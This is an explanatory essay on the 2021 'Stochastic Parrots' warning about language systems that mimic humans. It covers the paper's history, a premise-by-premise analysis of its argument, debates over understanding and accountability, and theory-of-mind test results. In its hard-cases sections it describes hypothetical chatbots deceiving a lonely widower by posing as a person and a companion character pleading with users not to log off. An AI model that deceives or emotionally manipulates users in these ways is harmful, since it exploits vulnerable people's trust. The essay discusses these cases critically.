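# Harms from language systems that believably mimic humans

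## The 2021 warning about systems that mimic humans

A language system believably mimics humans when people take its output for a person's words, or respond to it as they would to a person even if they know a machine produced it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are the best-known example, and some companies offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. The phrase comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which warned researchers in language technology that "applications that aim to believably mimic humans bring risk of extreme harms." Emily Bender is a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru was co-leading Google's ethical AI team when they drafted the paper.

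The warning takes up three sentences of the conclusion. After the claim about extreme harms, Bender and colleagues call work on synthetic human behavior "a bright line in ethical AI development". They write that its downstream effects need to be "understood and modeled" so that developers can block foreseeable harm to society and to particular social groups. They also ask for research on the benefits, harms and risks of mimicking humans, and want developers to choose tasks concrete enough that affected communities can take part in the design.

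The "bright line" passage in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* seems to call for something weaker than a ban, although the phrase usually means a rule without exceptions. The passage sets a condition, that the effects be worked out first, and it also asks for research on the benefits, which would be odd if the aim were an outright ban. Weil (2023), in *You Are Not a Parrot*, a profile of Bender for New York magazine, quoted the passage and concluded that blurring the difference between human and machine "has the power to unravel society", a more sweeping claim than any in the paper.

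The warning does not define "believably" or "extreme", two of its most important words. The best guide to "extreme" is probably the preceding paragraph of the conclusion, which lists stereotyping, denigration, growth in extremist ideology and wrongful arrest. The words "aim to" limit the warning to systems that developers intend to mimic humans, so it leaves out systems that people treat as human even though nobody designed them for that.

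### How the paper came about

Most of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" addresses the question in its subtitle, "Can Language Models Be Too Big?" It covers the energy and money that training consumes, the web text that is too vast for anyone to document, and the research effort that goes into beating benchmarks. The passage on mimicry comes afterward as a further point. It does not really depend on size, since it would also apply to a small program that fooled people.

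In the talk *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) said the paper began with an exchange of private Twitter messages with Gebru. Four more researchers joined from Google, and a team of seven met the 7 October 2020 deadline for FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Bender described the result as a survey and position paper with no new data analysis or experiments, so its warning rests on argument and other people's findings.

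The draft had cleared Google's internal approval process before submission. By Bender's account, Google asked Gebru in late November either to retract the paper or to take the Google authors' names off it. Gebru objected, and Google fired her on 2 December. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, gave a different account. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), he told colleagues that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". By his account, Gebru had set conditions for staying at Google that the company would not accept. Dean complained that the draft ignored recent work on making models more energy-efficient and less biased, and that Google had had only a day to review it, but none of his reported objections concerned mimicry.

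MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that by 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against Gebru's dismissal. The conference's main reviewers had finished before the story broke, and the organizers announced acceptances on 22 December. In February 2021 Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other co-lead. The paper appeared in March under four names. One was "Shmargaret Shmitchell", which Weil explains as Mitchell's way of marking that a group of authors had been erased. The three missing names are Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson.

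All this brought the paper far more readers than a position paper normally gets. Bender told an audience in 2022 that most of them had probably first heard about it in the news.

### Language models, chat assistants and communicative intent

Bender and colleagues define a language model as a system trained to predict strings. Given some text, it assigns a likelihood to each possible next (or missing) token, which can be a character, a word or a longer string. The idea dates from 1949, and working versions from the early 1980s. For decades these models ran inside other programs, where users didn't see them. A speech recognizer or translation program would generate several candidate sentences, and the language model would help pick the most likely one. Older models used only the last few words, usually five or fewer.

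The Transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, handles much longer stretches of text than earlier designs, so its output can stay on topic for paragraphs. It also kept improving as developers made it larger. Google's BERT, from 2018, had 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and 16 gigabytes of training text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes of training text. To generate text with a model like GPT-3, a program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text so far, and repeats.

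At this stage the model only continues text. The paper reproduces an example from McGuffie and Newhouse, who studied how extremists might use GPT-3. They gave GPT-3 an opening about a Russian mercenary group, and it continued in a question-and-answer format. It wrote both the questions and the answers, which is plausible as the continuation of a document but works poorly in a conversation.

A language model needs further training to become a chat assistant. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which data workers or users evaluate the system's output and developers use those evaluations to adjust the model again (Bender, 2026, in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*). Replies like those the raters liked become more probable. The developer then puts the tuned model behind a chat window, where its output appears in turns and uses "I".

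This extra step goes beyond the 2021 paper's definition, because the evaluations contain information about what people wanted from a reply. How much difference that makes is disputed. Bender maintains that today's assistants, like their predecessors, only manipulate linguistic form.

Form here contrasts with communicative intent, which is what a speaker means to convey to a hearer by saying something. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020; NLU is short for natural language understanding) gives the fullest statement of the idea. It defines meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of all expressions in a language and I is the set of all communicative intents. M contains the pairs (e, i) for which a speaker can use expression e to evoke intent i. To understand someone is to recover i from e.

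Words alone rarely reveal a speaker's intent, because one expression can serve many intents. Bender and Koller therefore add a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs each expression e with its standing meaning s, the part that stays the same in every situation. They borrow an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark, in which someone reports that a photographer asked them to "do a Napoleon". The standing meaning identifies only a French emperor. The listener has to think about cameras, poses and what a photographer might want to work out that the phrase refers to tucking a hand inside a coat. The speaker starts with an intent i and picks an e whose s will fit the occasion. The listener recovers s from e, then works out i from the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind.

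A model trained on text alone sees many expressions, but neither their conventional meanings nor the intent behind them. Bender and colleagues therefore call such a system a "stochastic parrot" because it strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. They argue that readers supply the missing intent themselves. Attributing human qualities such as feelings or intentions to something that is not human is called anthropomorphism. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) urge people to describe computer systems by their function instead.

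### The harms the authors listed

Bender and colleagues introduce their list of harms with a single explanation, which is that people readily take any fluent text in their own language as something a person meant and is accountable for. This explains some of the harms well and others hardly at all.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" begins its account of harms with stereotypes. Training text from the web contains patterns such as "woman doctor", which implies that doctors are men, or the word "tantrum" for a woman's account of sexism. A model trained on that text reproduces the patterns and may amplify them. Readers from the stereotyped group are harmed directly, while other readers have the stereotype reinforced and may go on to discriminate. The generated text can also end up in the training data of later models. The paper's concern covers text labelled as AI output as well as unlabelled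 text, so the harm doesn't depend on readers being fooled about the source. Readers do have to take the text as meaning something, so the harm fits the broad sense of mimicry (people respond as they would to a person) but not the narrow one (people believe that a person wrote it).

Openly abusive output does harm in much the same way, but its effects are sharper and can extend to violence. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" adds one harm that does depend on a mistake about the source, which is damage to the reputation of whoever readers think wrote the words. By 2021, Gehman and colleagues had already provided solid evidence that models like GPT-3 could produce toxic sentences from harmless prompts. For the effect on readers, the paper relied on general psychological research into microaggressions and stereotype threat (the strain of facing a stereotype about one's own group). Developers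 have since worked on reducing abusive output. Weil reported that OpenAI used contract workers, including some in Kenya who made $2 an hour, to tag the worst material so that the company could remove it. That method works better for slurs than for phrases like "woman doctor", which contain no offensive word to tag.

Biased classification does not involve mimicry. A program that sorts people or documents, such as one that ranks job applications, may use a language model or numerical representations of words derived from one. If the representations are biased, the program's decisions may be too. Bender and colleagues call this case especially pernicious because it is largely invisible, both to the person operating the program and to the people it sorts. They make a similar point about search engines that use a language model to expand a query. The language model's text doesn't have to reach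 a reader in either case, so the harm doesn't depend on anyone mistaking it for a person's words.

The harms from bad actors depend almost entirely on readers believing that a person wrote the text. Someone who wants large amounts of plausible text, and does not care whether it is true, can easily generate it with a model. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" gives the examples of term papers, social media bots and extremist recruitment. McGuffie and Newhouse had shown that GPT-3 could produce posts in the persona of a conspiracy theorist. A recruiter could fill a message board with such posts, and a newcomer would feel surrounded by like-minded people. The deception fails once the newcomer learns that these people do not exist, much as a term paper fails once the teacher learns that the student did not write it. Of the harms the paper lists, recruitment could have the gravest consequences,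 since the victims include anyone the recruits go on to attack. It was also the most speculative. McGuffie and Newhouse needed at most two attempts for each example they published, which shows that the text was easy to produce in 2020, but not that anyone had joined an extremist group because of it.

Fluent mistranslation is a more unusual case because a real person wrote the original and meant something by it. A translation program can get the content wrong and still produce a smooth sentence, which a reader who cannot check the source will attribute to the author. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cites the arrest of a Palestinian man over a mistranslated Facebook post, the only item on its list illustrated with an injury to a particular person. The paper raises the concern that better models will make this problem worse, since clumsy phrasing at least warns readers that something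 may be wrong. The harm depends on people taking machine output for someone's words. Yet a translation program is not designed to pass for a human in the way a chatbot might be, so the best-documented harm in the paper is an awkward fit for a warning about applications that "aim to" mimic humans.

The last risk Bender and colleagues describe is leaked training data. Large models reproduce parts of their training text closely enough that a determined user can extract personal information, and the researchers who demonstrated this found larger models more vulnerable than smaller ones. Even information that was already public can cause new harm when someone gathers it in one place and gives people another way to find it. Bender and colleagues separate this risk from the others because it doesn't depend on the text seeming coherent. They are right about leakage, but the same is true of biased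 classification, which they group with the risks that do depend on coherence.

### What the list leaves out

The fourteen-page paper devotes only three sentences to its claim about extreme harms, and it never lists the harms specific to mimicry. In the examples where deception matters most, a third party does the deceiving: a recruiter, a cheating student, or someone running a bot. The paper barely considers people who knowingly chat with a machine for an hour. It mentions automation bias, the habit of relying too readily on automated output, when it introduces the harms, but it doesn't develop the point or mention emotional dependence.

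"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" does not discuss how a friendly chatbot might affect the people who befriend it, although a footnote cites a 2020 article on XiaoIce, which its developers described as an empathetic social chatbot. The article is cited only to support the point that steering a model's output toward a certain style or topic does not give it communicative intent. The footnote offers one way to distinguish steering from intent, which is to ask whether the system, or the organization deploying it, is accountable for the truth of the output. Other researchers later studied the effects on users and supplied most of the specific harms that people now associate with the warning.

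Part of the explanation is surely that few people in 2020 had exchanged messages with a large language model. Ordinary users mostly encountered the technology as a hidden part of other products, such as Google's search engine, which already used BERT. In September 2022 Bender revisited the paper's concerns and said that development had not slowed down. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later, and a million people signed up within five days. CTV News reported that OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026 and passed a billion active users later that year. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* puts ChatGPT alone at more than a billion weekly users.

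When a system has a billion weekly users, even rare harms affect many people. If a chat assistant seriously hurt one user in 100,000 in a given week, a rate that no ordinary trial would detect, 10,000 people would be hurt. Bender and colleagues wanted researchers to model such effects in advance, with the participation of affected communities. Companies released the systems to the public first, and much of the evidence about mimicry now comes from people who were already using them.

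## The argument from mimicry to harm, premise by premise

The list below reconstructs the reasoning of Bender and colleagues, who never set it out as a numbered argument. They explain why fluent text misleads people three pages before they give their warning, and leave readers to connect the two. The wording of the list is not theirs, and they might object to parts of it.

1. People read fluent text as the act of someone who means it and answers for it.
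2. Behind text that a language model generates there is no such intent and no accountable speaker.
3. So people form false beliefs about the text and its source, and act on them.
4. At scale the resulting harms are severe, and they fall unevenly.
5. So developers should build systems that believably mimic humans only once they understand the effects.

Most of the controversy is about premise 2, particularly whether language models understand anything. But the argument depends more on another claim in premise 2, that nobody is accountable for the text.

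### Why readers look for a speaker

Words alone don't settle what a speaker intends, so Bender rejects the common idea that understanding means unpacking a meaning the author put into the words. Readers have to imagine a mind behind the text, which works reasonably well even when they are wrong about the author.

Bender and colleagues point out that people reading a stranger's words build a partial model of who the stranger is, even when the stranger isn't present. Readers can't interrupt to clear up a doubtful point, as listeners can, but they still project a mind onto the text, according to Bender's lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026).

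An example from the lecture illustrates the other half of premise 1, that speakers are accountable for what they say. Someone wondering aloud whether to take an umbrella asks a friend if it is raining, and the friend says yes. When the first person takes this as advice to bring the umbrella, the friend objects, "I didn't say that." The friend publicly committed to the claim that it is raining, and would deserve some blame if the sky were clear, but can disown the advice because the listener only inferred it. People constantly keep track of such commitments, which makes sense only if there is someone to hold to them.

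Hardly anyone disputes that readers do this with human authors. Psychologists would need to study how far the habit extends to machines and what triggers it.

### The octopus on the cable

The best-known support for the claim that no intent lies behind generated text is a thought experiment in Bender and Koller's "Climbing towards NLU". Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyperintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen either island, but it is extremely good at finding statistical patterns. After listening long enough, it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A sends. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

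Small talk goes well, since so much of it is routine. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks what B thinks. The octopus does not know what a coconut is and could not build the device, but it can send back the sort of compliment B used to send, and A will probably be satisfied. Finally, an angry bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus cannot help, because no earlier exchange covers this and inventing something useful would require connecting the words "bear" and "stick" with bears and sticks, when it has only ever encountered the words.

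Bender and Koller conclude that a learner can't get meaning from form alone, but their catapult example is more useful for the argument about harm. A correspondent who could not have tried A's catapult praises A for inventing it, and the praise seems meaningful only because A assumes that B meant it. The problem isn't visible until A has to rely on the answer.

The octopus story resembles the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces perfect Chinese replies by following a rulebook. Searle granted that the replies were perfect but denied that anyone in the room understood them, whereas the octopus eventually fails. Bender and Koller's argument relies on that failure, and Searle's does not. This makes their argument easier to test, but also easier to weaken if a system passes the test.

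In an appendix, they gave the plea about the bear to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and its continuations were no help. They also gave it the words "Three plus five equals" and got wrong answers. They argued that this sum was beyond any pure language model. Today's chat assistants handle both requests easily. The bear was an unlucky choice because the web, unlike the octopus's cable, has plenty of advice about bears. The prediction about arithmetic was too pessimistic.

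### What would count as understanding

Part of the disagreement is about what "understanding" means. Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, separates three views. Understanding as mapping requires an absolute link between forms and meanings, and people who hold this view often think that only humans have access to the meanings. Moore puts Bender and Koller here, along with Searle. Understanding as reliability requires only that a system respond as one would expect of a person who understands. What happens inside is irrelevant, so a lookup table with a sensible reply for every possible input would qualify. Understanding as representation requires that a message reproduce in the listener an internal representation close enough to the one the speaker intended. On this view, someone who blurts out a correct answer without thinking has not understood the question.

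Whether the octopus understands depends on what understanding is. If understanding is mapping, the octopus never understands, however well it performs. If understanding is reliability, it understands once it can handle the bear and other surprises. If understanding is representation, someone would have to examine its brain to find out. Moore favors representation but accepts that reliable behavior is necessary, and concludes that the models of 2022 understood parts of language, though not as people understand one another.

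Moore also doubted that developers could close the gap just by making models bigger. PaLM, a Google model, cost about $10 million to train by one estimate. Moore extrapolated from it that a model with perfect scores on a set of English tests would cost $1 billion, and thought this seemed infeasible. That judgment now looks wrong, since global investment in AI came to $252.3 billion in 2024 alone, according to a figure that Bender cites.

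Another of Moore's points has held up better. When a friend replies sensibly to a message about being unhappy, nobody needs to check how the friend's mind works, because people can assume that other people are built much as they are. They make the same assumption about a chatbot, but it may be false. In Moore's example, no one can assume that a chatbot shares the human inclination to coo over babies. Even a fairly capable system could therefore fail where a person would not, and its users would have no reason to expect it.

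The Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, by Bommasani and colleagues (2021), had already made a similar division, between what understanding is and how anyone could detect it. On the first question, it distinguishes three views of understanding, as having the right internal representations, knowing what would make sentences true, or being disposed to use language in the right way. It concludes that skepticism about whether future models could understand language may be premature, partly because foundation models (large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks) can learn from images, sound or sensor readings as well as text.

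### What models have done since

The 2021 paper claims that generated text lacks communicative intent and is not grounded in "any model of the world" or any model of the reader's state of mind. Researchers have since looked for world models inside language models. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. They could work out the positions of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to match. The model had learned to represent a very small world, the Othello board, from form alone.

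The mathematical results of 2026 are even harder to reconcile with the claim that such systems only appear to make sense. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presents that proof along with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The coherence of a proof that passes a mechanical check can't be merely "in the eye of the beholder", as Bender and colleagues describe coherence, because the check doesn't rely on a reader to fill in what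 the proof leaves out.

None of this quite refutes the octopus argument, which concerns a learner with access only to form. As Moore notes, Bender and Koller accept that a model could acquire some meaning if its training tied words to images. Developers now routinely train models on images, and they also reward models for answers that pass a test, such as code that runs correctly. Such training gives a model a kind of contact with the world that the octopus never had. So the thought experiment may be sound but still describe today's systems poorly.

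Bender does not accept that such achievements show understanding. In her 2026 encyclopedia article, she argues that claims about "reasoning" extrapolate from scores on particular, finite test sets. Her alternative hypothesis is that the system is modeling which word forms tend to occur together, while the testers take it to be doing something else. Until someone can explain how a system built this way produces the right outputs better than chance, she considers the claims unsupported. She was blunter in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance," and compared consulting one to asking a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* describes her public debate on the question with OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, lead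 author of a 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in a language model.

Her point about test sets holds where the answers may have leaked into the training data, or where a model can exploit quirks in the questions. It has little force against a problem that nobody had solved. The Magic 8 Ball comparison can't be right if she means it literally, because the odds of finding a valid proof by luck are negligible. She may mean that training rewards likely text, and that likely text is only sometimes true. This was a fair description of GPT-3, and probably still fits much of what assistants write on subjects where nobody checks the answers. It fits much less well where developers train a model against a test of correctness.

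The 2021 paper is more convincing on communicative intent, since a system could represent the world accurately and still have nothing that it means to tell anyone. Salvaggio (2026), in a line-by-line reading of the paper's parrot passage, suggests that the text mediates the intent of the company that built the model, with the user's prompt starting the process. Bender and colleagues write that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener", yet much of the web consists of people doing just that. Salvaggio responds to this objection by comparing the model to a dog, which can go to church but cannot be Catholic. He argues that the data preserve the form of the sharing without the intent.

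Salvaggio has the most trouble accepting the claim that generated text reflects no model of the reader's state of mind. He writes that an entire industry now calibrates this text to an imagined reader, for instance by training on human feedback. This seems right, and it strengthens the case for concern, because text that developers have tuned for approval will tend to please its readers whether or not anything in the system intends kindness.

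### Speech without an accountable speaker

Understanding and accountability can exist without each other, but they are easy to confuse because human speakers normally have both. A parking meter that displays "Pay here" understands nothing, but the city is accountable for the instruction. An anonymous person posting medical advice may understand it perfectly, but nobody can hold that person accountable for it.

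Bender and colleagues closely link the risks of synthetic text to the fact that it can enter conversations "without any person or entity being accountable for it." They say this accountability includes responsibility for truthfulness and also affects what the words mean, quoting the writer Maggie Nelson: "Words change depending on who speaks them". "You're fired" ends a job when an employer says it and is a joke when a colleague does. If nobody is speaking, readers will usually still choose one of these meanings, though they have no basis for the choice.

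As a statement about the world, "nobody is accountable" is too strong. A company chose to train the model, and another may have chosen to put it in front of customers. Bender herself now uses a weaker formula. When an organization hands decisions to software, she writes, accountability becomes "harder to trace (though no less present)". She takes her explanation from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 identified four causes:

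- so many people have a hand in a computer system that none of them seems responsible for it;
- software licenses disclaim liability;
- everyone accepts bugs as normal;
- people blame the computer because it is the nearest thing to the problem.

All of these apply to a chatbot, and the last gets worse when the chatbot writes "I'm sorry, that was my mistake." An apology normally shows who accepts the blame, but a chatbot can't pay compensation or lose its job. Bender and Inie recommend that people assign agency to those who use a system, not to the system. Under that rule, people would say that a company's software printed an apology, and would then naturally ask what the company intends to do.

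Sometimes the blame falls on the wrong person. Bender uses Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for cases where the human nearest to an accident, such as the safety driver in a self-driving car, takes the blame and so protects the organization that built the system. She also discusses Diella, a chatbot the Albanian government had set up for citizen services. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella would count as a cabinet minister and decide public tenders, to avoid corruption. Bender replies that if these decisions need judgment, the people elected to make them are shirking. A losing bidder can demand an explanation from a minister, and a court can send a corrupt one to prison. Giving the chatbot a minister's title suggests that it can be held accountable in the same way.

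Premise 2 should therefore say that readers imagine a speaker who chose these words and can be held to them, and that there is no such speaker. This version does not depend on what models understand. Even if a future model understood everything people wrote to it, readers would still be wrong to think that its promise bound anyone, or that the writer of "I checked this" had a reputation to lose.

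If the claim that these systems don't understand language is false, the argument still leads from mimicry to harm, but the list of harms changes. A system that understood language would presumably not turn a greeting into a threat, so the risk of fluent but wrong translations would shrink. The danger from extremist recruiters would grow, because a persona that understood a lonely newcomer would be more persuasive.

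The argument would be weakened more if its claim about accountability became false. Employers already answer for things their employees say, without having approved each sentence. If companies answered for their chatbots in the same way, readers who assumed that someone was accountable for the words would often be right. That would remove part of the problem even if the output stayed the same.

### Some hard cases

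A system that understands perfectly and poses as a human is the clearest test of whether the wrong depends on a lack of understanding. Such a system might write to a widower for months as a woman of his own age, with a childhood, a job and a bad knee. It follows everything he says, but it still deceives him about nearly everything he cares about: whether she exists, whether she gives anything up to spend time with him, and whether they could ever meet. He is wronged even though the system understands him, and its understanding would make the deception more effective. A human swindler could do the same to him, but the police might find the swindler, and one person can deceive only a limited number of widowers at once.

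Another weakness in the argument is that the absence of intent behind words is not enough to make them harmful. An actor who says "I love you" on stage does not mean it, but the audience comes to no harm because everyone knows what a play is and the playwright and the company answer for it. If the actor puts on a white coat in an advertisement and recommends a pill, some viewers will take the actor for a doctor, but they can still complain to the advertiser. With a chatbot, users may not know that the words are a pretense, or there may be no one responsible for them.

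Role-play that the user asked for seems closer to theater. Suppose a student practicing for a job interview tells an assistant to act as a skeptical employer. The exercise depends on the human-like behavior, which doesn't deceive the student about anything. Here the argument fails at premise 3, and a warning that covered this case would be too broad.

What happens inside a role-play can have effects outside it. If a make-believe employer states a rule of employment law, a student practicing for interviews may rely on it in a real one. If a user asks for a romantic partner and the character begs them not to log off, they may lose sleep even though the begging is fictional. The user's request is consent to the performance, but not obviously to all of its effects, particularly when a company that profits from longer conversations designed the character.

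### Users who know it is a machine

The role-play case leads to the most common objection to premise 3, which is that people who open ChatGPT know it is a computer program, so it is unclear what false belief they hold.

The objection is correct for some users, who read fluent text without taking it as anyone's word. Bender and colleagues themselves imagine such users asking a model for "dangerous knowledge", such as how to avoid taxes, while knowing that the answer is synthetic and not credible. These users treat the output as a clue to what the training data contain and use it to improve their own searches.

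A user who knows that a program is a machine can still wrongly believe that it looked up a figure before stating it, that a doctor reviewed its medical advice, or that "I'll remember that" is true. Labels that read "AI" correct mistakes about what produced the text, but not these other beliefs. People form such beliefs when they treat text as the act of someone who is responsible for it, so premise 1 helps to explain them.

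Bender herself answers that interpretation is reflexive, so people still imagine a mind behind words that a mechanical process produced. She mentions the secretary of Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. The secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program in private. This suggests that people can respond to a program as they would to a person without holding any false belief they would admit to.

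That answer saves the premise but makes it harder to establish. Readers cry over characters in novels without being harmed, so a human response to something that is not human can't be harmful in itself. Premise 3 would have to be that people form false beliefs, or respond in ways that would make sense only with a real speaker, and that some of them then act against their own interests or someone else's. How often this happens is an empirical question that no general argument about language can settle, and the answer will differ between a tax question and a year of nightly conversation.

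Premise 4 depends even more on evidence, most of it about effects on society as a whole. The 2021 paper does give a reason to expect that the harms will fall unevenly, since the people who bear the risks of language technology are often not the ones who benefit. Privileged speakers are overrepresented in the training data, so stereotypes in the output are more likely to be about other people. Voice assistants serve people who can afford the device and speak a variety of the language it can handle. This reasoning is plausible for biased text, but it less clearly applies to harms specific to mimicry, where the people most at risk might be the lonely or the very young, in any social group.

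### What kind of line

The first four premises are claims about what happens. Premise 5 is a claim about what developers should do, so it needs a moral assumption that the other premises do not supply. The "bright line" that Bender and colleagues draw can be interpreted in two ways.

As a prohibition, it would mean that developers must not build systems to mimic people believably, whatever the benefits. Nobody could argue their way around such a rule case by case, which is an advantage, but it would also forbid the student's practice interview. To justify it, one would need to show that the harms outweigh all such uses, or that companies can't be trusted to tell the good uses from the bad.

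The line can be read as a duty of foresight, under which developers must work out the effects first. This reading is closer to the passage, and it fits the methods that the paper recommends. One is the pre-mortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and reasons backward to the causes. Another is value sensitive design, a set of techniques for identifying everyone a system will affect, including people who never use it, and designing around what they value. Bender and colleagues want this work done before researchers become so attached to an idea that they stop responding to evidence against it.

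It is hard to decide how much foresight the duty of foresight should require. Developers running a pre-mortem in 2020 could have predicted that some people would fall in love with a chatbot, but not how many would or how they would be doing two years later. Some effects appear only after very large numbers of people have used a system for a long time, so requiring developers to understand them before release would amount to a prohibition. But if the duty requires only a sincere attempt, a company could meet it by holding a workshop and then launch on schedule. A workable version would probably let developers add users only as they gather evidence about the effects, with the strictest requirements for products whose effects are hard to reverse. The 2021 paper does not discuss this.

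How much of these systems' value would be lost under either version of the duty depends on how much of it comes from mimicry. Large language models had improved automatic captions, which help deaf people, but Bender and colleagues argue that this doesn't make larger models the only effective way to improve them. Similarly, the proof of the local smoothing conjecture didn't require a system with a name, a personality or expressions of feeling. Developers could drop those features from many products, and users would lose little of what they came for. But a companion system's resemblance to a person is what the company is selling, so even the weaker duty could keep such a product off the market for years.

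## Misreading social meaning: who was upset, and what was meant

A system can cause trouble between people just by summarizing their messages badly, even if it never poses as anyone's friend. Much of what people write to each other carries social meaning, which is what their words show about feelings, intentions and relationships beyond the literal content. "Do what you like" literally gives permission, but between siblings it is often a complaint.

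In an invented group chat, four siblings are planning their father's birthday. Dan writes that he has booked a table for Saturday. Ruth, a nurse, answers that Saturday is lovely and she will wave from the night shift. Maya writes, "Ouch, Dan." Dan says he asked for dates twice and nobody replied. Ruth writes, "Honestly, it's fine, have fun without me." Sam, who has been at work all day, asks an assistant what he missed.

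The summary could name the wrong person and report that Maya is upset about the booking. Maya wrote the most openly emotional message, but she was wincing on Ruth's behalf. Sam would then try to console the wrong sister. The summary could name the wrong feeling by taking "lovely" literally and reporting that Ruth is pleased with Saturday. Sam would then see no problem and do nothing. Or the summary could correctly report that Ruth is hurt but get an intention wrong. It might add that Ruth wants the others to go ahead without her, when she is probably hoping that someone will offer to move the dinner, or that Dan left her out on purpose.

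It is also possible that Ruth really doesn't mind. Someone who has known her for thirty years could probably tell, but the messages alone aren't enough to tell.

Avoiding these errors requires what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. Researchers have spent several years testing whether language models have it.

### How GPT-3 did in 2022

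Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, gave GPT-3 two sets of questions about people. Each question in the first set, SocialIQa, describes an everyday situation in a sentence or two, asks about someone in it and offers three answers. The researchers showed GPT-3 up to 35 solved examples and took the answer it rated most likely. Its best score on 1,954 questions was 55 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing, and people scored more than 30 points higher than GPT-3.

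GPT-3 consistently scored 5 to 15 points higher on questions about the protagonist than on questions about anyone else. In one situation, Aubrey is making extra money by babysitting Tracy's children for the summer, and the question is what Tracy will want to do next. People chose letting Aubrey know she is appreciated. GPT-3 chose saving up for a vacation, which is a sensible guess about what Aubrey would want, rather than Tracy.

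The other set, ToMi, adapts a test that psychologists give to young children. Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room, Ann moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know about the move. ToMi contains many program-generated stories of this kind. GPT-3 scored 90 to 100 percent on questions about where an object was or had been, but at most 60 percent on questions about where somebody thought it was. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50 percent. GPT-3 often seemed to give the object's latest location, which is correct only if the person saw the move.

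Sap and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training data, which was mostly "static" text such as news articles, books and encyclopedia entries. People write such text for strangers and leave out what everyone already knows, including much of the common sense about how people treat each other. The text also shows the words the writer chose but not the alternatives. If someone asks where Taylor lives and is told "Somewhere in the U.S.", they infer that the speaker doesn't know or won't say, because a more specific answer was possible. Static text also doesn't show how its readers reacted, whereas people in a conversation find out at once when they have been misunderstood. Finally, most text follows one main character and describes that character's thoughts much more fully than anyone else's.

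The point about main characters fits the babysitting mistake well but explains less about ToMi, where the stories hardly have a main character. Sap and colleagues also thought making models bigger was probably not the best fix. Later models did much better, but developers had changed the training as well as the size, so the improvement doesn't show whether size alone would have been enough.

### Where models now match or beat people

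By early 2025, models scored higher than the average person on written tests of emotional knowledge. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to six systems, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each system took each test ten times. The systems averaged 81 percent, compared with 56 percent for people in the tests' original validation studies.

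In a typical question, an unpleasant supervisor is leaving Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness (the answer is relief). Other questions are about what someone should do about a feeling, such as how to respond when a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before a meeting. The correct answers came from experts or psychological theories, so a high score partly shows that a system has absorbed what psychologists think. The human scores came mostly from students and online workers. Even so, a gap of 25 points is large, and these systems do know a fair amount about emotions.

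Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *CogToM*, tested 22 models on more than 8,500 questions based on 46 kinds of psychological task. Llama 2, a model from 2023, scored around 50 percent, while the best models of late 2025, such as GPT-5.1, scored above 80. Most models typically scored between 80 and 95 percent on emotions, desires and non-literal speech. The older kinds of task have become too easy to separate good models from one another.

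In *CogToM*, language models were weakest at working out what another person can perceive. Their median score was about 20 percent, worse than guessing among four options. Group chats raise a similar problem because people join late, mute the conversation or miss a message. Whether Ruth was being sarcastic may depend on whether she had seen Dan's earlier requests for dates.

The evidence on tactless remarks is older and more mixed. To test whether people recognize such remarks, psychologists use short stories about a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful or awkward without meaning to. In one, Sarah spills coffee on a new dress and tells her friend Helen that she was going to wear it to Helen's surprise party. Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 such stories in English and German in November 2023. Two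 people scored the answers by the standard manual, and GPT-4 came close to human accuracy.

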